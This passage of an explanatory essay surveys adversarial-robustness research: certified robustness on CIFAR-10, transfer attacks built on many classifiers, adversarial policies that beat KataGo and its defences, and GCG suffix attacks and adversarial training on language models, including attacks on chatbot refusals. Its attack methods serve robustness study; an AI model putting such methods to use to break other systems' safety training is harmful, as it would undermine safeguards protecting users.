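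Real pictures somewhat resemble this example. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. All the directions after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variation, so a small change can erase what they contain. Yet when given only these directions, an ordinary network labelled about 85% of new pictures correctly. The first 16 directions account for about 72% of the variation, but when given only those, a network labelled about 43% correctly.

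They then removed the directions in between, leaving the 16 strongest and the many weak ones. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, while a network built for robustness reached only 35% under attack. Much of the information that makes CIFAR-10 easy for ordinary networks is therefore too faint for a robust classifier to rely on.

Prach and Lampert also measured how robustness grows with the number of real training pictures. They built networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, which makes it easy to certify how large a change each answer can withstand. They measured the share of new pictures that the network labelled correctly with a certificate covering every change of length up to 0.14. The usual limit of 8 levels per value allows changes more than ten times as long.

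On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised this share by about five points, with total compute held constant by training for fewer epochs on larger sets. More compute without more data helped less, and its benefit levelled off. The share can't exceed 100%, so the gain per doubling must eventually shrink, and on MNIST the curve had already begun to flatten.

The same networks were large enough to fit their training data. After 3,000 epochs of training, a fully connected network labelled nearly all of CIFAR-10's training pictures correctly, with a certificate that no change of length up to 1 would alter the label. It had nearly achieved what the law of robustness associates with a large network, a close fit with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but it did far worse on new pictures, which were still easy to attack. Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity was not the current bottleneck,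 though they expected larger networks to help once training sets were orders of magnitude larger.

This is evidence, at least on CIFAR-10, against Branwen's suspicion that defences fail because small networks cannot be robust. Here a small network was robust on the 50,000 training pictures, and it failed because that robustness did not generalise to other pictures.

### Attackers who combine models

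All the robust accuracies above assume an attacker with full access to the classifier. An attacker without access has to use other networks to create the altered picture, which works better with more networks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built altered pictures on between 1 and 64 publicly available classifiers and tried them on seven others. They set themselves a hard task. The attack counted as a success only if the target gave a particular wrong label, such as "ship", and the change to each value could not exceed 8 brightness levels. The results followed

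attack success rate = α × log T + C

where T is the number of classifiers the attacker used. Each doubling of T therefore added about the same number of points. The value of α depended on the target's design, and C also depended on the wrong label and other details of the attack. As with Zimmerli and colleagues' line, this can't continue past 100%.

The direction in which an attack should change the picture differs from network to network. Averaging the directions from about 30 networks mostly cancelled them out, so the attack stopped making progress. Liu and colleagues instead used a method that looks for changes harmful to all the networks at once. Such a change exploits a weakness that the networks share, which is why it often works on networks the attacker has never seen.

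Larger combinations also worked better against defended classifiers. The attack success rate rose by more than 20 points against two adversarially trained networks and by more than 30 against a defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. The 20-point rise may not apply to the best current models, because at least one of the two networks was trained on one-step attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues had found that such training gives little protection against stronger attacks. The same approach worked on commercial systems that combine vision and language.

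These results make Branwen's idea of running several different models side by side less promising as a defence for image classifiers. The 64 networks included many different designs, and images altered to fool more of them were also more likely to fool an additional one. Every new public classifier, whatever its size, gives attackers another model to use when developing such images.

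## How a superhuman Go program was beaten

Gleave and colleagues tested the first adversarial policies against simulated humanoids that played below human level, so the victims' weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Even against these weak players, the attack did not always work. In a sumo game where falling over loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

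Go programs seemed much harder to attack. They learn through self-play, which works somewhat like adversarial training. If one copy of the program wins by exploiting a weakness in the other, further training tends to correct that weakness. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found early signs that a stronger program can be easier to exploit. They trained attackers against two versions of DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero that had learned to evaluate positions in different ways. The stronger version won about 77% of its games against the weaker one. But an attacker won about 40% of its games against the stronger version and only about 20% against the weaker one.

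The attacker's win rate rose to around 90% when it started against an AlphaZero that barely searched and moved on to ones that searched more. Wang and colleagues, who found the cyclic attack, read the published curves as showing win rates of 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits, meaning it examined 800 positions before each move. They estimated that this AlphaZero's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. It was still unknown whether a clearly superhuman program could lose this way.

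### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. For any position, KataGo's network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead through promising sequences of moves. Without search, KataGo chooses moves from the network's probabilities alone and plays about as well as a weak professional. The team estimates that it becomes superhuman at around 128 search visits per move.

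The team called their method victim-play. The adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network starts with random weights and has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the main victim. It needs about a forty-eighth as much computation per position.

The adversary also searches ahead, usually with 600 visits, and uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its own network would work for self-play, but here it would mislead the search because KataGo plays very differently. Using KataGo's network alone takes little compute but ignores KataGo's own search. Predicting the replies exactly would require repeating that whole search for each one, which would multiply the compute by KataGo's number of visits.

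An adversary learns little if it loses every game, so the researchers used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, the researchers let KataGo search too, with 2 visits at first and eventually 131,072. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method trains a network to predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point.

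### The pass attack

In Go, players take turns placing a stone on an empty point of the board or passing, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring rule in these games, players score one for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in an area that only their stones border. People usually agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The rule in these games has no such step, so a player who wants the points there has to capture nearly all of the hopeless stones by filling the empty points around them.

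The first adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. These stones were hopeless, but KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored its corner, while KataGo got no points for the empty areas that still had the adversary's stones in them. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. In a sample of 250 games, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. The network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 once the adversary passed.

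Wang and colleagues answered the objection that people don't score games this way by saying they had switched off the options that make KataGo end games as people do. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others.

The first version of the research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against a nearly superhuman KataGo. When the team repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack no longer worked once KataGo used a little search (32 visits or more). Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* quoted the researchers' early suggestion that "search may be a viable defense" if nobody found better attacks on programs that search.

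They then patched KataGo by hand, forbidding it to pass while it had a legal move outside territory that was already secure. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which played about as well as before. But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo had to move, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

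### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. This adversary discovered the cyclic attack. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a small, compact group that a good player would consider dead (unable to avoid capture). KataGo surrounded this group with a ring of stones. From move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, and somebody who had played for a few months might have found the moves to do it. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result.

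For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed above 99%, and often it collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary gives up so much of the board that it needs the capture to win. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's page of game records, lists eight games against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

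KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that novices can beat, which is evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a flaw rather than by being better at Go. A novice on the team beat both this cyclic adversary and the pass adversary. The researchers then let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

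### Up to ten million visits

The cyclic attack, unlike the pass attack, worked against a KataGo that searched:

| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against the pass attack? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

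KataGo is already far stronger than any person at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million it takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large to be.

The adversary's win rates in the last rows could probably have been higher. In five of the nine games it lost to KataGo with 1 million visits, the adversary reached a winning position and then blundered, because its search modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the researchers let it simulate just 100 visits of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in three of those five positions.

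Wang and colleagues also tested search on individual positions. Their expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary, each from the last moment when KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with its original 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in eight with 500,000. More search seems to improve KataGo's judgment as well as make its play harder for the adversary to predict.

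But the attack changed as the adversary trained against more search. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's fatal mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in a sample of wins by the earlier adversary. KataGo therefore had to search further ahead to find the capture. When the team gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in every one.

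### What the exploit cost to find

Training the pass adversary took about 20 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre processor. The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days, or six years, of processor time, spread over many processors. These amount to 0.13% and 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Much of the hundredfold difference comes from search, because each game against a victim with many visits takes a lot of computing. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

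The attack appears to take less training when measured in games. The cyclic adversary trained on about 1 million games, just under 2% of KataGo's roughly 57 million. The humanoid adversaries had needed between 1.5% and 3% as many time steps as their victims. By this rough measure, KataGo's far greater skill did not increase the training needed for an exploit, relative to the victim's own training, though KataGo's search did.

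These figures come from a search that succeeded, but the team nearly cancelled it. A team with a fixed budget might have stopped, and KataGo would have looked secure against this method. After about 220 million of the 545 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the strongest network when it played without search, mostly by capturing large groups that were not rings. It still won almost no games when the network searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps the adversary had switched mainly to capturing rings, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million.

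### Other programs and an unaided human

The researchers then tested the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

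Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better playing without a computer's help. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same Go server, a version of KataGo that somebody else ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

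Other people have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The six years of computing therefore had to be done only once, and anyone who knows the idea and plays Go well can now use it. Pelrine did not need access to the victim's network either. This is the project's most worrying result for developers who rely on exploits taking a lot of computing to find.

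### Skill and network size

More training did protect KataGo against crude attacks. Playing without search, a network from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. The best of the team's simple scripted opponents won 45% of games against the strongest network, but only when KataGo played Black without search. None of the scripted opponents did well once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

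KataGo's skill did not protect it against the cyclic attack and may even have made it more vulnerable. The finished adversary did much worse against a very early KataGo network than against the strongest one. The team's expert suspected that the early network, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring. It did not seem any better at detecting the trap. The early network was easy to beat in other ways, and an adversary had learned to do so early in its own training.

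The experiments provide much less evidence about network size. The curriculum included networks with 6 to 40 blocks, but the larger ones had also trained for longer, and the adversary changed as it moved from one to the next. The closest test of size used a newer 60-block network that had not yet trained on ring positions. It lost all 50 of its games with 200 visits. Judging by its blocks and channels, it had only about 2.3 times as many parameters as the 40-block network, whereas Branwen thought KataGo might be a thousand times too small. A proper test would train networks of very different sizes on the same games, give them equal search, and use the same compute to attack each.

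The pass attack gives a hint about capacity. Near the end of those games, the adversary's small network predicted the final score with a typical error of less than 2 points. KataGo's network, nearly 50 times larger, had a typical error of about 223 points. A small network can therefore evaluate such positions well if it has trained on them, which fits Barak's view that the problem is what training covers. Branwen could answer that the adversary's network only has to evaluate one peculiar kind of game, and that a network may have to be far larger to evaluate both those positions and all the others correctly.

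## Whether defended Go programs are harder to exploit

KataGo had no defence against ring-shaped groups when the cyclic attack first beat it, so it was unclear how much a defence would help. Tseng and colleagues tested three. David Wu, KataGo's developer, had already started the first by adding ring positions to the program's training. The researchers built the other two, one by alternating rounds of attack and defence and the other by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of each defended program, using the same method as before.

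### Ring positions added by hand

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions that already contain a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the new networks learned to beat the original adversary. But the attackers trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

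Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received a full year of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspected that KataGo's extra training had left fewer shapes that worked.

The researchers started another adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had discovered rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the gift attack, which relies on Go's superko rule, a ban on moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses.

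The gift would not help KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo's network also receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Wu investigated the mistake and reported in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless and the rule almost never affects the result. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from those games.

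The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which this network becomes superhuman, but its win rate fell as KataGo searched more. According to Wu, the blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so a search soon gets past it.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

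### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method covers only attacks that somebody has already found. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained each against the other in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its skill at ordinary Go. Once its win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

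Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included their games. It remained vulnerable when it searched very little. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended network when both used 4,096 visits.

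The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group they placed inside the ring, which was very large in the second round and small and diamond-shaped in the last. An amateur would answer all of these attacks the same way, by capturing the inside group before the adversary captures the ring, but each variation was enough to make KataGo lose again.

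The researchers also trained two adversaries against the final version without giving them access to the eight earlier ones, which is closer to an outsider's position. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones "in atari", meaning they can be captured on the next move. KataGo ignores them and loses a long, winding ring of stones. The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the stalling adversary won 91% and 5%. Further training brought little improvement.

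These two adversaries and the gift adversary use 600 visits, slightly more than their victims' 512. Even without any search, they won between 13% and 29% of games, so extra search alone doesn't explain their wins.

### A transformer instead of convolutions

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch through self-play. It has about 29 million parameters, close to the 26 million in the 2023 and 2024 KataGo networks they attacked. It reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professional players.

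The original cyclic adversary had trained only against convolutional networks, but it still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network trained for comparison, so its attack does not depend on a weakness unique to transformers.

The researchers concluded that slightly more depth would not help the 16-layer transformer, though they did not rule out a much deeper network. If 16 layers were too few to analyse a whole board, the transformer should do better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. But it was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, and it misjudged an 11×11 ring position that the researchers constructed.

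A mixture of the two designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a ten-block network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The test used 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary had already built a ring. The adversary won about 24% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same million human games.

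The mixed network seems to have had fewer parameters than the convolutional one, judging by the versions that Ju and colleagues built for smaller boards, so its advantage probably did not come from size. But they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the pure transformer also looked fairly safe until someone retrained the adversary against it.

### What the new attacks cost

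The table gives each adversary's win rate at three levels of search by the victim. "Total compute" is the compute used to train the adversary, including any older adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim. "New compute" covers only the last stage of training, calculated from the times Tseng and colleagues report. Someone who already has the older adversary needs to run only that stage.

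| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Total compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% | 10% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% | 4% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% | 5% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, one fixed shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% | 3% |
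| Ring positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, large rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The original attack used 10% of its victim's compute here, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The transformer's percentages are high because it took only 563 processor-days to train, compared with more than 20,000 for each of the other victims.

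Wu's additions did not steadily increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. The last stage of training took about 1,155 processor-days for the May 2023 attack, 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network and 293 for the one on the May 2024 network. This last attack won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for its predecessor. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier run was slow because its curriculum was long and the attacker had settled on a narrow form of the attack. The later attackers also started from a more experienced adversary, as would anyone who continued the work.

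In the nine-round experiment, training the defences took 282 processor-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairing a known weakness therefore takes far less compute than finding it, but this doesn't help the defender much because it has to do both.

### Less exploitable in which sense

None of the three defences eliminated exploits, and every defended program still makes blunders that an amateur would avoid.

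There is better evidence that fewer lines of play are exploitable. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. Old adversaries win almost no games once KataGo has trained on their games. Against networks trained on ring positions, new cyclic adversaries won between 47% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% before any defence. But the win rate also depends on how long the adversary trained, and nobody has measured how many kinds of ring still work, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

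Whether exploits take more effort to find depends on how much the victim searches. At a few hundred visits, the nine rounds did not help. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended network.

The defenses may have helped at several thousand visits. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 processor-days of training. The stalling adversary won 5% after about 2,434 processor-days, most of them inherited from the original. *Beyond the Board* likewise concludes that new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

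But two failed attempts are limited evidence. The original adversary also made little progress against search for hundreds of processor-days before it suddenly improved, and the atari adversary stopped training at 1,401 processor-days. Exploits that survive deep search do exist, because the ninth adversary found one without training against more than 512 visits. However, it had practised against every earlier version of the defended program, an advantage an outsider would not normally have.

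More search also helps only a little against the best attacks. Tseng and colleagues used a copy of the victim with fixed search as an ordinary opponent to compare with each adversary. The victim needed less additional search to overtake this copy than to overtake the strongest adversaries. Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, so people can reuse them as they did the original.

### Too many kinds of ring

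Wu's explanation for these results starts with the many ways a ring can vary. A ring can be large or small, and it may or may not contain an eye, an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. The ring may be in a race with another group outside it, and every group involved can have a different number of empty points next to it. If ring fights differed in only ten yes-or-no ways, there would be 1,024 kinds, and nine rounds of defence that each repaired one kind would leave 1,015 unrepaired.

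Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces many of them and few rings. The network therefore learns rules that suit ordinary groups and applies them to rings, where they can fail. Go Magic gives one of Wu's examples, which concerns how players judge whether an eye is real. They usually look at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two of them, the eye is normally false and the opponent can eventually destroy it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false by this rule. People find this surprising too, but they can usually learn the idea from a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

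This would explain why the new adversaries kept finding rings. Once an adversary has found one kind that wins, it gains nothing by finding a second, so each adversary reveals a single weakness and leaves others for later ones to find. It would also explain why the variations look trivial to a person. Wu considers the problem fundamentally "still unsolved" because hand-made examples fix most cases but leave rare combinations that fail.

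Wu's explanation at first included convolutions. Early in 2023, in a discussion under the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, he suggested that KataGo had learned a simple method that passes information about empty points from each stone to its neighbours. He thought such a method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that the main cause was convolutions combined with a shortage of ring positions. The transformer's defeat counts against the role of convolutions but not against the shortage of ring positions.

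Branwen, who had also suspected convolutions, accepted that he was wrong. He suggested instead that the adversaries delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to predict, and that the search then ignores the moves that lead to it. That may partly explain why the cyclic attack still works against deep search, but it doesn't fit the gift attack, where the disaster is only a few moves away.

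### A network a hundred times larger

The explanations make different predictions for a network trained on the same games as KataGo's May 2024 network but with 100 times as many parameters, or about 2.6 billion.

If convolutions caused the vulnerability, a larger convolutional network would still be exploitable, but a transformer of the same size would not. However, a small transformer has proved exploitable too.

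If KataGo is a thousand times too small, as Branwen estimated, the larger network would still be too small, but only by a factor of ten. It should then be much harder to exploit than today's networks, including through mistakes unrelated to rings, such as the gift.

On Wu's account, the larger network's training would include no more rings than the small one's and would do no more to teach it how they work. A new adversary should need roughly the same amount of training to beat it, though running the larger victim would take more compute. Size could still help indirectly if larger networks need fewer examples of each kind of ring, as larger language models seem to need fewer examples of each attack.

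The existing evidence fits Wu's account better, but it covers only a small range of sizes. Tseng and colleagues enlarged their transformer during training from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, or from about 8 million parameters to 29 million. Its vulnerability to two cyclic adversaries appeared early and showed no sign of declining, apart from a brief drop at each enlargement, when the new network started from random values. The larger versions had also trained for longer and played better, so this result does not isolate the effect of size.

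KataGo's May 2023 and December 2023 networks allow another rough comparison. Judging by its blocks and channels, the May network had about 110 million parameters, around four times as many as the December network. The attackers spent about the same amount of new compute on each, and at 4,096 visits they won 47% of games against the May network and 65% against the December network. Size may have contributed to the difference, but the attack on the December network started from the adversary that the May attack had produced, and the two networks differed in design and in how much they had trained on rings.

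No published test appears to vary network size while holding the attacker's compute fixed. No one seems to have published an attack on a KataGo network released in 2025 or 2026 either, so the newest evidence on KataGo's defences concerns the May 2024 network. KataGo also introduced a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not use it because supporting it would have taken extra engineering work.

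According to KataGo's update log, volunteers began using a network with 40 blocks and 768 channels for self-play in April 2026. By the same rule of thumb, this network has roughly 250 million parameters, about nine times as many as the May 2024 network. In August the project began switching self-play to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The log does not include the transformers' parameter counts or information on whether they resist cyclic attacks.

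### Remedies nobody has tested on Go

If the problem is that self-play rarely produces rings, a different kind of training might produce them without human help. In ordinary self-play, KataGo plays only against copies of itself, which have the same blind spots. Population-based training keeps a collection of different strategies and trains new ones against them. Some strategies might discover rings, and the others would then have to learn to defend against them.

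Equilibrium-seeking training is designed to directly find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Programs using such methods have beaten professional poker players, and one called DeepNash learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest that both approaches might find and remove weaknesses like the cyclic attack automatically, but they tested neither.

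They also propose more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a defender could train against many more than nine, and programs that keep learning while an attacker searches for an exploit. Every successful adversary in these experiments had the advantage of practising against a program that had stopped learning. The second proposal would remove that advantage.

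## Language models: whether defence keeps up with attack

Experiments on language models provide the controlled comparison of model sizes that is missing for Go programs. Howe and colleagues attacked two families of models, using the same methods at every size. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a difference of about 1,500-fold, and the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

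They turned most of the models into classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. The six tasks included detecting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations and checking whether two passwords match. Even the smallest model labelled 98% of ordinary emails correctly. In a seventh task, Qwen chatbots had to refuse harmful requests.

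Every attack added a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually at the end of the text. The simplest attack tried random strings until one worked. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs white-box access. It started with ten arbitrary tokens, used the model's gradients to shortlist replacements, tested 128 of them, kept the best and repeated the process. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

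### Larger models without adversarial training

Size alone made models more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen classifiers were somewhat more robust on two tasks, but not on spam.

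Qwen chatbots resisted attacks meant to get past their refusals better with every increase in size. But these chatbots had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

The spam result fits poorly with Branwen's expectation that size alone would help. Each task had 20,000 training examples, so going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the number of parameters per example from about 6,000 to 335,000. If the law of robustness sets a threshold in that range, crossing it did not make the models harder to attack. But the threshold may lie elsewhere, and the law may not apply to text.

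Extra compute helped attackers much more reliably. Their odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew roughly as a fixed power of the compute they used. If that power were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double the odds. The power was usually somewhat smaller for larger models, so the same proportional increase in compute raised the odds less.

### What adversarial training adds

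Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks in rounds. Each round added 200 new attacks, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the ordinary data and all the attacks so far. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Models that started out more robust kept their lead without extending it.

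Larger models also kept most of their robustness when the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, while many small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model, whatever its size, was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

Training on random strings, a weak attack, helped small models more than larger ones. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from learning to ignore odd text at the end of an input, while larger models need more sophisticated examples to improve.

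### Reading the attack-against-defence curve

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs per example to succeed 2% of the time as a function of the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so where the curve has slope s, doubling the training compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by 2ˢ.

On spam, the slope was below 1 at every model size. For example, if the slope were 0.8 and the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much compute as before to keep its success rate at 2%. An attacker that also doubled its compute would have 15% more than it needed, so its success rate would rise above 2%. After ten doublings, each side would use 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but the attacker would need only 256 times as much, so it would have four times what it needed.

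The early results Gleave described in 2024 implied a slope of about 1, so the published results are somewhat worse for defenders. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the defender had not trained against.

The slope of the curve determines how much each side gains from the next doubling of compute, while its height determines how much compute each side needs in total. Larger models had higher curves, so attackers needed more compute against the same amount of defence. If this trend continues, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend. A developer that only adds adversarial training to one model would keep falling behind attackers, but might avoid this by also enlarging the model.

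### The cost of defending a model ten times larger

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data to measure how the amount of adversarial training needed for defence grows with model size. He registered the method before looking at the outcomes. For eight models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he calculated the amount that brought the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack down to 10% without much loss of ordinary accuracy.

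On spam, the compute needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent ran from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute to defend. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, takes ten times as much, because every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. If defending the smaller model took 0.1% of its pretraining compute, defending the larger one would take about 0.04%.

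| Task | Exponent | Defence compute for a model ten times larger | Share of pretraining, compared with the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 4.0 times as much | 40% |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 2.2 times as much | 22% |
| Password check | 0.40 | 2.5 times as much | 25% |
| Longer word | 0.49 | 3.1 times as much | 31% |

The exponents may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained small models for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated the compute needed to defend the small models. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, so they are too few to settle whether the exponents are too low.

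Attackers can have an advantage even if defence compute falls as a share of pretraining compute when models grow. Canale measured that share across models of different sizes. The slope below 1 instead compares defence with attack on a single model, and it means that the defender loses ground when both sides double their compute.

The two results are also consistent about the effect of size. Each step of GCG runs the victim more than a hundred times, so the compute needed for an attack grows in proportion to N, as pretraining compute does. By a rough count, 128 steps against a 200-token email take about 4 millionths of the victim's pretraining compute at every size. The defence took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. It therefore used about 800 times as much compute as one attack on the smallest model, but only about 80 times as much as one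 on the largest.

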